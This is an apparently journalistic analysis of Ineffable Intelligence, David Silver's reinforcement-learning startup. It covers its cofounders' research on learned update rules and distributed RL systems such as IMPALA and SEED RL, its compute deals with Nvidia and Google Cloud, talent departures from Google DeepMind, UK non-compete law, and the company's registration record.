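The Next Web's May article treats this question as open. It quotes Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's estimate of a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some system will be able to train a more powerful successor by itself. Some forecasts now have shorter timelines. jefftk noted in November that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027.

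Luo and Li call learned update rules a "foundational milestone" on the way to recursive self-improvement. That is reasonable, since a system that redesigned itself would probably change how it learned. But a better learning rule could also matter a great deal without recursive self-improvement. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), by a DeepMind researcher, lists recursive self-improvement as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with scaling up models and data, technological paradigm shifts, and better coordination between agents. A discovered rule that greatly outperformed human-designed ones could be a paradigm shift even if people continued to run the research.

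### Recursive Superintelligence's approach

Recursive Superintelligence has made the loop its main goal. It came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion, close to Ineffable's. Richard Socher, Salesforce's former chief scientist, leads it with seven cofounders, including Yuandong Tian. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, was one of two lead investors, and Nvidia has invested in both Recursive and Ineffable.

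According to The Next Web, the company plans to first train a system with the abilities of "50,000 doctors", probably meaning people with doctorates, to automate AI research. It would then run what it calls a "Level 1" autonomous training system, which it aimed to launch publicly in mid-2026. The automated researchers would build everything else. By contrast, Ineffable's plan for a superlearner doesn't depend on automating its own staff first.

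The two companies still share an idea. Jeff Clune, another of Recursive's cofounders, proposed in 2019 that AI might come from a process that generates its own learning algorithms and training environments, among other things. Oh's 2020 paper cites that proposal and describes its own goal as similar to one part of it. A discovered learning rule could be useful to both companies, whatever they think about human text.

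### What Oh's hiring suggests

Kahn's inference is well supported if it means that Ineffable will try to discover learning rules. Oh runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable and worked on the 2020 rule with Silver and Czarnecki. InstaDeep studied a related technique while Laterre was there. These people would be unlikely to start a reinforcement learning company and leave out a method that several of them helped develop.

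Oh's appointment is limited evidence that the company will have AI discover its own learning rules. He is an expert in reinforcement learning who has worked with Silver for years, so Silver would have had good reason to hire him even if the company planned to write every algorithm by hand. Their joint publications are better evidence of the company's likely direction.

Ineffable hasn't said that it will automate any of its research. On its page about the company, Sequoia promises "the world's most powerful reinforcement learning algorithms", and NVIDIA writes that the system "may require novel model architectures and training algorithms". Either phrase could describe algorithms discovered by machines or by people. Outside researchers conducted the two November 2026 studies of Disco103, so those studies aren't evidence of Ineffable's plans.

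The company's known vacancies don't settle whether it is trying to have AI discover its own learning rules. One is the job in simulated universes that Fast AI Jobs listed. Another, which Rocketlist listed as *DevOps / Platform Engineer*, involves running computer clusters and sharing their graphics chips among many tasks. A programme for discovering learning rules would need both kinds of engineer, but so would ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation.

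There is much less reason to think that Ineffable is pursuing recursive self-improvement. Its staff probably use language models to write code, as most software engineers in the field now do. That wouldn't break the rule against training the superlearner on human data, because the models would be helping its designers, who have also read a great deal of human writing.

Ineffable also doesn't need Oh just to use DiscoRL. DeepMind released Disco103 and its code under a licence that allows commercial use, so any rival can download them. Oh adds experience of getting the discovery process to work, which the company would need to repeat it in its own worlds. Those worlds would probably run more slowly than Atari games. At 100 steps a second, a single simulator would take nearly 11 years to produce the 34 billion steps that went into Disco57, so the company would have to run many simulators at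 once.

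## The engineering and computing power the plan needs

Three of the six cofounders (Espeholt, Laterre and Gorham) work on part of the engineering needed to run that many simulators, or on paying for it.

Reinforcement learning needs different engineering from language-model pretraining because the system has to produce its data as it trains. In pretraining, the text already exists, and engineers mainly have to get it through the chips quickly. *SRL* (2023), a paper on training with more than ten thousand processor cores, divides the work into simulating the environment, running the network to choose actions, and adjusting the network afterwards. The simplest programs do these one at a time.

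Suppose one batch of experience takes six seconds to simulate, three seconds for choosing actions and one for learning. A program that does these steps in turn takes ten seconds per batch. Simulators usually run on ordinary processors (CPUs), while networks run much faster on accelerators such as graphics chips (GPUs) or Google's TPUs, so an expensive accelerator would sit idle for six of those ten seconds. If all three steps ran at once, on different batches, a batch could be finished every six seconds. Adding machines for simulation would shorten that further, until the accelerator became the bottleneck. Engineers have to work out the right mix of machines again whenever researchers change the size of the network or the complexity of the simulated world.

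### IMPALA and out-of-date experience

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) splits the work between many "actors" and a central "learner". Each actor is a program that runs a simulator. It copies the learner's latest policy, plays a set number of steps, and adds a record of its observations, actions and rewards to a queue. The learner runs on an accelerator and uses records from many actors at a time to update the policy. A slow simulator therefore delays only its own actor, whereas in some earlier designs it delayed the whole batch.

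The drawback is that the learner may update the policy several times while an actor is playing, so the experience it receives comes from an older policy. For example, suppose an actor in the corridor copied a policy that goes left half the time, but the learner's policy now goes left only 20% of the time. The starting position is worth 2.77 under the new policy (0.8 × 2.96 + 0.2 × 2). If the learner used the actor's trips without correcting for the change, it would estimate 2.48, because too many of them went left.

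Espeholt and his colleagues corrected for this with a method called V-trace. It calculates a target for the learner's estimate of future reward:

target = V₁ + w₁δ₁ + γw₁w₂δ₂ + γ²w₁w₂w₃δ₃ + …

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

wₜ = min(1, new policy's probability of the action ÷ old policy's probability)

V₁ is the learner's current estimate at the starting position, V₂ its estimate one step later, and so on. Each δ (delta) measures how much better or worse a step turned out than estimated. The weight w reduces the influence of actions the new policy would take less often than the old one did. The general formula allows two separate caps on the ratio, but the researchers set both at 1, which worked best in their tests.

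In the corridor, a left-hand trip has a ratio of 0.2/0.5, so its weight is 0.4. A right-hand trip has a ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which the cap reduces to 1. If the learner's estimates for the later steps are already correct, the targets are:

- Left: 2.77 + 0.4 × (2 − 2.77) = 2.46
- Right: 2.77 + 1 × (2.96 − 2.77) = 2.96

The actor went each way equally often, so the average target is 2.71, much closer to the true 2.77 than 2.48 was. Without the cap, the average would have been exactly 2.77. But the weights multiply along a sequence of actions, and twenty steps with a ratio of 1.6 would give a combined weight of about 12,000, so a single record could outweigh all the others. The cap prevents this but adds a small, steady error.

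The correction mattered much more on some tasks than on others. The researchers tested it in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks built on the Quake III engine. Agents scored 229 with V-trace and 95 with no correction in an exploration task, 31 and 5 in a game of laser tag, and 47 and 40 in another task. When the researchers filled half of each batch with old, stored experience, which made the lag much worse, the exploration score rose to 251 with V-trace and fell to 85 with no correction.

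With 500 CPUs, one GPU and a small network, IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second, or about 21 billion a day. That speed made it practical to train one agent on many tasks. A single agent trained on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks averaged 46.5% of human performance, slightly more than the 44.5% averaged by 30 specialists trained on one task each, so practice at one task seems to have helped with others. On 57 Atari games, which have less in common, the single agent averaged 177% of human performance and the specialists 958%. Ineffable wants one system to learn everything, but whether its agents benefit from variety may depend on how much its simulated worlds have in common.

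### SEED RL and the price of experience

IMPALA's actors had to run the network themselves, usually on CPUs, which are poorly suited to it. Each actor also needed frequent fresh copies of the network. In *SEED RL*, Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues (2019) calculated that a system handling 100,000 observations a second with a 30-megabyte network would have to move 148 gigabytes a second between machines. Only 2 of those gigabytes would be observations.

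SEED RL runs the neural network only on the central accelerator, while the actors run the simulators. After every step, an actor sends its observation to the learner, which chooses actions for many simulators at once and sends them back. The neural network no longer has to be copied to the actors, but every simulator has to wait for a reply from the learner at every step. The team kept the connections permanently open to shorten the wait, and gave each actor a dozen or more simulators so that it could run one while others waited. The policy can still change in the middle of a game, so the system still needs V-trace or something like it.

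The researchers reported these speeds on DeepMind Lab, using the same network throughout:

| System | Accelerators | Simulators | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 1 GPU | 176 | 30,000 |
| SEED RL | 2 TPU cores | 312 | 74,000 |
| SEED RL | 8 TPU cores | 1,560 | 330,000 |
| SEED RL | 64 TPU cores | 12,480 | 2.4 million |

Espeholt (2020), in *Massively Scaling Reinforcement Learning with SEED RL*, presents the last figure as an 80-fold improvement over IMPALA. SEED RL did run 80 times as fast, but much of the gain came from extra hardware. He estimates that IMPALA would have needed 14,000 CPUs to match the speed SEED RL reached with 4,160, so SEED RL needed about 30% as many CPUs for the same speed.

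The cost per frame is a fairer measure. At Google's prices in September 2019, a billion frames of DeepMind Lab cost $90 with IMPALA and $25 with SEED RL. With a larger network, the costs were $236 and $54, so SEED RL's advantage grew. Its advantage was smaller in Google Research Football, where a billion frames cost $553 and $345, because the simulator is expensive to run and SEED RL can't make it cheaper. Ineffable would face the same limit if its worlds were complicated.

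A system processing 2.4 million frames a second could collect the 34 billion steps used for Disco57 in about 16 hours, since each step in these tests covered four frames. But collecting experience faster doesn't always mean learning faster. With 64 TPU cores, the agent needed far more frames to reach the same score as with eight. On Atari, SEED RL reached a median of 1,880% of the human score in 2.2 days, compared with five days for an earlier system. The researchers then nearly doubled its speed with more simulators, larger batches and a simpler input, but the final score fell to about 1,000%.

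They suspected that the problem in DeepMind Lab was a lack of variety. A learner gains little from ten thousand nearly identical records. They noted that Dota 2, a much richer game, had allowed effective training with enormous batches. If they were right, Ineffable needs varied worlds as much as chips, and would waste most of the money it spent on a large cluster running a repetitive simulator.

SEED RL also wasn't the fastest design in every setting. *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* (2020) compared it with a new design that synchronized the actors and learner. On an easy football task with 16 simulators and one GPU, the new design ran 829 steps a second, compared with 609 for SEED RL, and reached a better average goal difference (3.55 versus 1.50). This was a small test by the new design's creators, on far less hardware than SEED RL was meant for.

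Espeholt's two systems, IMPALA and SEED RL, still influence current designs. Farr (2026), in *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX*, places one of two widely used designs in the same line of work. Farr's own version keeps the actors' policy a fixed distance behind the learner's. It can also train a language model by treating each word or word fragment as one action. In two hours on a single GPU, it raised a small model's success rate in a number-guessing game from 10% to 31%.

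Language-model labs therefore have much the same engineering problem in post-training, and many more people work on it now than when Espeholt built IMPALA. His experience is valuable to Ineffable, but almost any of its competitors would benefit from it too.

Espeholt also worked on weather forecasting. The original *MetNet* (2020) forecast only rain and snow, up to eight hours ahead. *Deep Learning for Day Forecasts from Sparse Observations* (Andrychowicz, Espeholt and colleagues, 2023) extended this to 24 hours and added wind, temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture condenses). Its model, MetNet-3, learned from radar, satellite images and 942 American weather stations. It learns to match what the instruments recorded next, whereas a reinforcement learning system takes actions and earns rewards. The project combined large streams of awkward data, which the researchers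 called "an inordinate engineering challenge". It also relied on real measurements, which a superlearner confined to a simulator would not have.

### Ranked Reward: self-play for one player

Laterre has worked on a problem that more hardware can't solve. Self-play gives an agent an opponent of its own standard, but many useful tasks, such as packing a lorry, have no opponent. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) had the agent compete against its own recent results instead.

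Their agent packed boxes into the smallest container it could, and each finished packing received a score of up to 1, based on how close the container came to an ideal cube or square with no wasted space. The program kept the agent's last 250 scores and found the cutoff for the top quarter. A new packing earned a reward of 1 if it scored above the cutoff and −1 if it scored below. A packing that scored 0.92 would count as a win when the cutoff was 0.90, but as a loss once the agent had improved and the cutoff had risen to 0.95.

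If matching the level had always counted as a win, the agent could have kept collecting rewards without improving. The program therefore decided ties at random, except that a perfect packing always counted as a win.

With ten boxes, agents trained this way learned faster and ended up better than agents that received the plain score. A conventional optimisation program also found the best packings at that size. With more boxes, the agent did better than the program, which sometimes barely found a valid packing in five minutes, about the time the agent took.

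The method works best when all the problems are about equally hard, as they were here. Otherwise the agent may score badly only because the boxes were an awkward shape, and learn to avoid choices that weren't mistakes. A threshold that rewarded the top quarter worked best in training on ten boxes, but one that rewarded the top half gave better results on larger problems.

Ranked Reward could be useful to Ineffable for tasks where the company can score an attempt but has no opponent for the program to play. But it doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards, which kept AlphaStar from succeeding without human games. If every attempt scores zero, they all tie, and the program assigns wins and losses at random. The method also leaves open who decides what counts as a good result, though that is easy for packing boxes.

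### Jumanji and the "Simulated Universes" job

SEED RL moved the network to the accelerator and left the simulators on CPUs. *Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023) moved the simulators to the accelerator as well. It is a set of 22 simulated problems, including route planning, packing, Sudoku and the Rubik's cube. They are written in JAX, a programming library that can compile a whole program to run on an accelerator. The chip can then simulate thousands of copies of a problem, choose the actions and adjust the network without sending data to and from a CPU. Laterre is the last of the paper's 24 authors, so he was probably a senior figure in the project.

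In one of the problems, an agent must connect pairs of points on a grid with wires that don't cross. Training on a CPU would have taken weeks. The agent reached 92% of the best possible performance in about 11.5 hours with eight TPU cores and in 1.5 hours with 128, so 16 times as many cores made training only a little under eight times as fast. Researchers can also make each problem larger or smaller, which suits an agent that has to begin with easy tasks.

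This approach now takes little computing power. Farr notes that an agent can train on a billion steps of Craftax, a survival game written in JAX, in under an hour on one GPU. But Craftax is a simple world, and Jumanji's problems are simpler still. Engineers have to write the simulator in a form that suits the chip, and a detailed world would use chip time and memory that the network also needs. It is still unclear how detailed a world can be and still run this way.

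Ineffable's vacancies suggest that it is writing its own simulators. Fast AI Jobs lists the "Simulated Universes" job under software engineering. A company that planned to use existing games would have little need for that role, so the job fits the investors' description of an agent in a purpose-built world. The plural "Universes" may mean that the company wants many different worlds, which would make sense given what happened to SEED RL when its experience lacked variety.

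Of the other two vacancies in November, one was in research and one in "Platform". The platform job suggests work on the computing system, as does an earlier Rocketlist advertisement for a platform engineer, which gave the company's headcount as 12. None of the listed jobs involves robots, laboratory equipment or collecting human data. This fits a plan to learn in simulation, but a handful of job titles is weak evidence, and a company this well connected probably fills many jobs without advertising them.

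### Chips from Nvidia, computers from Google

The company announced two agreements for the hardware in its first two months in public. The first was with Nvidia, and Parameter, a technology news site, dates it to 13 May 2026. According to Nvidia, engineers from both companies are working together on a system that can supply reinforcement learning agents with experience on a large scale. They are starting on Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's current generation of chips at the time, and will be among the first to try its successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia explains that agents that constantly act, observe and learn put unusual pressure on memory and on the connections between chips. The announcement doesn't give a sum of money or a number of chips, so the agreement is best understood as a research collaboration rather than a purchase.

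The second agreement, with Google Cloud, supplies computing power. The companies' press release of 16 June, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (PR Newswire, 2026), describes Google Cloud as Ineffable's "preferred cloud partner". Ineffable will use one of the largest clusters of A5X machines. A5X is Google's name for machines built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 GPUs so that they can work closely together.

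The companies have not disclosed the price, the number of chips, the length of the contract or the date when the whole cluster will be available. "Preferred" does not mean "exclusive", so Ineffable can presumably use other computers, including the British supercomputers on which Sovereign AI offers time.

These terms matter because computing could use up Ineffable's money much faster than the salaries of a few dozen people. If the company spent half its seed round, $550 million, on accelerators at $5 an hour each, it could run about 12,500 of them for a year. The real price could be quite different.

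This helps explain why someone from a venture capital firm is among the cofounders. Gorham works on fundraising and, according to Kahn, helped secure the Google agreement, though her exact part in the negotiations is not public. A better price would let the company run more experiments before it had to raise more money. Gorham's earlier work forecasting the semiconductor market is also relevant.

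Silver said that the company had "evaluated the space" and found Google the best fit for its reinforcement learning. That is plausible, because his engineers know Google's systems well and Espeholt's team released SEED RL with instructions for running it on Google Cloud. However, SEED RL's fastest results and the discovery of DiscoRL both used TPUs, Google's own chips, and the announced cluster uses Nvidia's. Espeholt's team wrote that any modern accelerator could work in principle, but moving such a system to different chips while keeping it fast takes considerable work. The collaboration with Nvidia may be partly meant to help with this.

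Google now invests in Ineffable and supplies its computing power, and it used to employ Silver and four of the six cofounders. Some of the money Google invested will probably return to it as payment for computing, and some of that will go to Nvidia, another investor, for the chips. Both companies can profit from Ineffable's spending even if its shares become worthless. Their investments are therefore weaker evidence of faith in Silver's method than those of Sequoia and Lightspeed, which make money only if the company succeeds.

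The arrangement also has risks for Ineffable. If it relies mainly on Google, it will depend on the owner of a direct competitor, Google DeepMind, for the machines it uses daily. Neither company has announced any terms giving Google access to Ineffable's research, and cloud companies routinely serve their rivals. Still, Google Cloud now has a commercial interest in the growth of a laboratory that recruits from Google DeepMind.

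## Why senior researchers leave Google DeepMind for new labs

Kahn presents Ineffable's hires as part of a wave of departures that has made DeepMind look troubled. One explanation is that Google has turned a research lab into a product division, so people who joined for the research now look for it elsewhere, especially when a rival pays more. Another is that senior AI researchers have long moved among a small number of employers, and Silver's former colleagues wanted to work with him again. Both can be true, but if these people left because of conditions at DeepMind, almost any well-funded lab could have recruited them, whereas few others could have if they left to follow Silver.

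None of the four who once worked at DeepMind appears to have said publicly why he left, so one can only infer their motives from conditions there, when they moved and what people in similar positions chose to do.

### Research at DeepMind since ChatGPT

Google declared an internal emergency when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined laboratory has increasingly focused on Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Other current and former employees said people left because of low morale, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

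DeepMind also made it harder to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting from them. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Tom Hurd, the founder of the data company Zeki, connects the rules with the departures, but they are a weak explanation for Ineffable's hires. Oh and Silver published DiscoRL in Nature six months after the Financial Times report, and Ineffable, which has published no papers, would be an odd choice for a researcher who left mainly to publish.

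Other complaints came too late to explain most of the moves. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates and that one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for long periods. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal, and Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over it in June. But Silver had left in January, and Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh were at Ineffable by the end of April.

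In late 2025, while Silver was on sabbatical, Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals, and it was OpenAI's turn to declare an emergency. He therefore left a laboratory that was briefly winning, with a method he considered limited. A disagreement about the direction of research fits those dates better than frustration at falling behind. (Google has since released Gemini 4, which is again among the strongest public models, so some of the summer's gloom is already out of date.)

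### The changes of August 2026

On 5 August Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over running the lab day to day as a senior vice president, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The same day, news broke that Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years at Google to found Discovery Loop with Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le.

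In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the changes would let Google speed up work on Gemini while Hassabis focused on long-term strategy and science. A spokesperson said that Hassabis's move and Dean's were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

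Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the reshuffle meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day. If so, Silver's colleagues had probably worked under this arrangement before they left. The announcement came too late to have prompted any move made in the spring.

### What the Zeki figures measure

The best numbers on DeepMind's departures come from Zeki, which shared them with Fortune in August 2026. Zeki uses its records of technical workers to predict which companies will innovate (Zeki Data, 2025), so its business benefits from publicity for striking findings. The analysis followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using information that was public in August. It excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff.

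DeepMind accounted for 49% of hires in such jobs across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Nolan writes that Zeki found no sharper fall for any major AI laboratory in any region. DeepMind could have hired as many people as before only if total hiring had grown by a factor of about 2.6 (49 divided by 18.6). Zeki estimates that research and engineering hiring across the industry grew 23% a year, or by a factor of about 1.9 over three years. If the region grew at that rate, DeepMind's hiring there fell by roughly 30%.

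Zeki also compared arrivals with departures worldwide. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. The recent figures for DeepMind and its competitors were:

| Company | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
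| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

DeepMind's staff is still growing by 27% a year. At that rate, it would double in about three years. OpenAI and Anthropic started with far fewer people, which makes high growth rates easier to reach.

The fall from 12 to 2 may also exaggerate the change. Google announced the merger with Brain in April 2023, and if Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals, the ratio for that quarter would be unusually high. The latest quarter was only about half over when Zeki compiled the data. A ratio of 2 is low for this industry, but comparing whole years would be more reliable than comparing these two quarters.

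Zeki found that over 12 months, specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan reports this as a net loss, but more people joined than left. With two arrivals for each departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists and 200 joiners about 31, so DeepMind would have gained 12, although their share of the staff fell. Nolan gives no equivalent figures for reinforcement learning, the speciality that matters most to Ineffable.

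Some departures also take time to appear in public information. Someone on garden leave may still list DeepMind as their employer, and someone who joins a secretive start-up may not update their profile for months. Apps, one of Ineffable's hires, would probably not appear in Zeki's figures because he managed projects.

Most of the people who left went to established companies rather than new laboratories. In the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went to all other destinations combined, including Microsoft, universities and start-ups.

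Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months* (2026), published in May, reported a separate count of 112 former DeepMind people who had started companies or seemed to be starting them. The figures came from Evertrace, which sells such data to investors. Only 38 of the 112 had definitely founded a company. The other 74 described themselves as working in "stealth", which often but not always means an unannounced start-up. Several of the founders had been interns at DeepMind, and one had only held a DeepMind scholarship. The count left out Czarnecki, whom Tech.eu described as Ineffable's chief scientific officer and "not a founder".

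### How a new laboratory competes

New labs usually can't match the cash that large companies offer. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that established companies pay some researchers millions of dollars a year in cash. Google and Meta also give them shares, which the researchers can sometimes sell within months. Google has offered some DeepMind staff large bonuses to stay.

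A new company can offer a researcher a larger share of itself than a large company can. Suppose a researcher can have $5 million a year for four years at a large company, or 0.5% of a new one. At Ineffable's April valuation, that stake would be worth $25.5 million on paper. If the company then sold a fifth of itself to new investors in each of two funding rounds, the stake would shrink to 0.32%. It would be worth $160 million if the company reached a value of $50 billion, and nothing if the company failed. Leaving aside tax and the new company's salary, the shares are worth more on average than the large company's pay if the chance of reaching $50 billion is above 12.5% (20 divided by 160).

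These numbers are invented, since Ineffable hasn't disclosed anyone's shareholding, but they show why the decision to join depends so much on what a researcher thinks of Silver's method. Someone who gave it a 5% chance of working would need another reason to join. A researcher who had already made a lot of money at Google could more easily afford the risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with both kinds of employer. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that their planned IPOs could bring larger gains than shares in an already public company. Both companies are also much closer to a payout than Ineffable. A researcher who wanted to get rich with the least risk would probably have gone to one of them, and Zeki's figures suggest that many did.

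A new laboratory can more easily offer researchers freedom from products. Google has to divide its chips between research, training the next Gemini and running an app that had more than 950 million monthly users in August. A company without customers can use nearly all its chips for experiments, provided it can get them. Ineffable's agreements with Nvidia and Google Cloud should help it do so. Dean gave a related reason for leaving. He told the New York Times that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

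Friendship and reputation matter too. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed him. Hurd told Nolan that an unusually large number of research-minded people were starting companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". That fits Ineffable, since most of its hires from DeepMind had already worked with Silver.

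The Next Web also counts status as part of what Ineffable offers, in the form of the cofounder title.

However, Silver's reputation doesn't attract everyone who has worked with him. Ioannis Antonoglou, a colleague on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI with Misha Laskin, well before Silver's company existed. Vinyals, AlphaStar's other leader, chose Discovery Loop.

Thore Graepel is the clearest case. He helped create AlphaGo, left DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and, like Silver, holds a post at University College London. Yet he started his own London company, Metis Reasoning, as Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, reports. Metis combines neural networks with an explicit record of what the system knows and how it knows it. Graepel said that the large laboratories are "so focused on the scaling hypothesis" that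 they neglect other research. (The scaling hypothesis holds that larger models with more data and computing power will keep improving.)

Graepel and Silver share that complaint about the large labs but have chosen different methods. This suggests that DeepMind's direction is part of why some senior researchers leave, and that their own ideas and friendships influence where they go.

Google has invested in both Ineffable and Discovery Loop, and sells them computing power. If Silver or Dean succeeds, Google will own part of the result, which it would not if they had gone to Meta.

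### Notice periods, garden leave and non-compete clauses

Moving to a new lab is slower in Britain than in California, where the law makes most non-compete clauses void. After resigning, a British employee must serve a notice period, which senior staff often spend on garden leave. A non-compete clause forbids working for a competitor for a fixed time after the employment ends. The Department for Business and Trade (2025) notes that such clauses can also forbid setting up a competing business, so they can affect founders as well as the people they recruit.

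DeepMind's employment terms became a public issue in the spring of 2025. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reports noncompetes of six months for many people who worked on projects such as Gemini, and up to a year for senior researchers, some of them on full pay. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* adds that DeepMind also used long notice periods. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, advised people not to sign such contracts. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes another former employee, who asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes selectively to protect sensitive work.

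A signed non-compete may still be unenforceable. Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains that British courts will generally enforce one only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and geographical area. Google could probably defend a long restriction more easily for someone who knew Gemini's unreleased methods than for someone who had spent the year on game-playing agents. But few people want to fight Google in court, and the government worries that employees obey clauses that courts wouldn't enforce.

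Ministers have considered changing the law several times. The previous government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but lost office before passing a law, according to Blake Morgan's *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review*. The present government raised the subject again in a working paper in November 2025. Withers' *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* (2026) says the options included a limit on length, a complete ban, and a ban for people paid less than a certain amount. Only the first two would help senior AI researchers much, since they earn far more than any likely threshold. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, supported reform, arguing that economic growth depends on people being able to change jobs.

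These restrictions may do less harm to Ineffable than to a company such as OpenAI. A lab that releases a new model every few months needs new hires to start right away, and some of what they know will be out of date after a year. Ineffable has no release schedule, and Silver is interested in skills his colleagues have built over a decade. Google could also waive or shorten a restriction, and it has more reason to do so for Ineffable because it owns part of the company. It is unknown whether Google did this for any of Ineffable's hires.

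### Whether new laboratories keep the people they hire

Other new labs have a mixed record at best. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion. One of her cofounders, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta before the end of the year.

In January 2026 two more cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Murati and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure. At least two other researchers left the same week. By August, roughly a third of the founding team had left, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*.

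Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has also lost a cofounder. Although it had raised $1 billion, Daniel Gross left for Meta.

Money was probably the main reason people left Thinking Machines. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with its staff told Kahn and Goldman that some were getting "insane packages" to return. The same person mentioned frustration about what the company intended to sell, though this had apparently eased. The Next Web doubts that money explains everything, because the company was seeking funds at a reported valuation of $50 billion and its founders' shares were already worth a great deal. Not having to build products may help a lab recruit researchers, but it may later become a problem if they can't see where the work is leading.

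Old friendships can also draw people away from a new company. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned together to a laboratory where all three had worked, and Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph. DeepMind could likewise approach Silver's team through former colleagues if it wanted them back.

Zoph's later moves support the view that people circulate among the laboratories. After six years at Google Brain earlier in his career, he left OpenAI for the second time by June and joined DeepMind in August as a vice president of research. Google can evidently still recruit a senior researcher during a reorganisation. The Next Web describes the leading laboratories as sharing "the same few hundred people". That is probably fair for those who have directed the training of a leading model, though the whole workforce is much larger (Zeki's figure is 20,900).

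Rehiring a researcher doesn't guarantee that he will stay. In 2024 Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern language models, with part of his start-up's team. He co-led Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026.

Thinking Machines lost three cofounders within about six months of its record funding round. None of Ineffable's six is publicly known to have left, more than seven months after its own round. No senior hires are publicly known to have joined since September, but someone who resigned from DeepMind on the day of the April announcement and faced a 12-month restriction couldn't start until late April 2027.

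Start-ups commonly release an employee's shares over four years and give none to anyone who leaves in the first year. If Ineffable follows that practice, the people who joined in the spring of 2026 have a strong reason to stay until the spring of 2027, whatever they think of the work. Whether they stay after that may be better evidence of their opinion of it.

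## Whether "cofounder" is the right word

The Next Web objected to the new title because Ineffable had given it to six people "who did not found" the company. Whether that is true depends on what founding a company involves. The official record shows only who registered the business, and that was neither Silver nor any of the six.

### The record at Companies House

Ineffable Intelligence Ltd was incorporated on 19 November 2025 as company number 16865241, according to CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a copy of register data from about the end of May 2026. Its registered office was in Altrincham, near Manchester, at an address that nearly 1,400 companies share. Such addresses usually belong to firms that handle official post for small companies, so this one doesn't show where anyone works.

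Kahn found from the register that George "Geordie" Rose had set up the company. It had no public formal connection with Silver for its first two months. Silver became a director in January 2026, after he had officially left DeepMind. A month later Rose was no longer a person with significant control, and in July he left the board.

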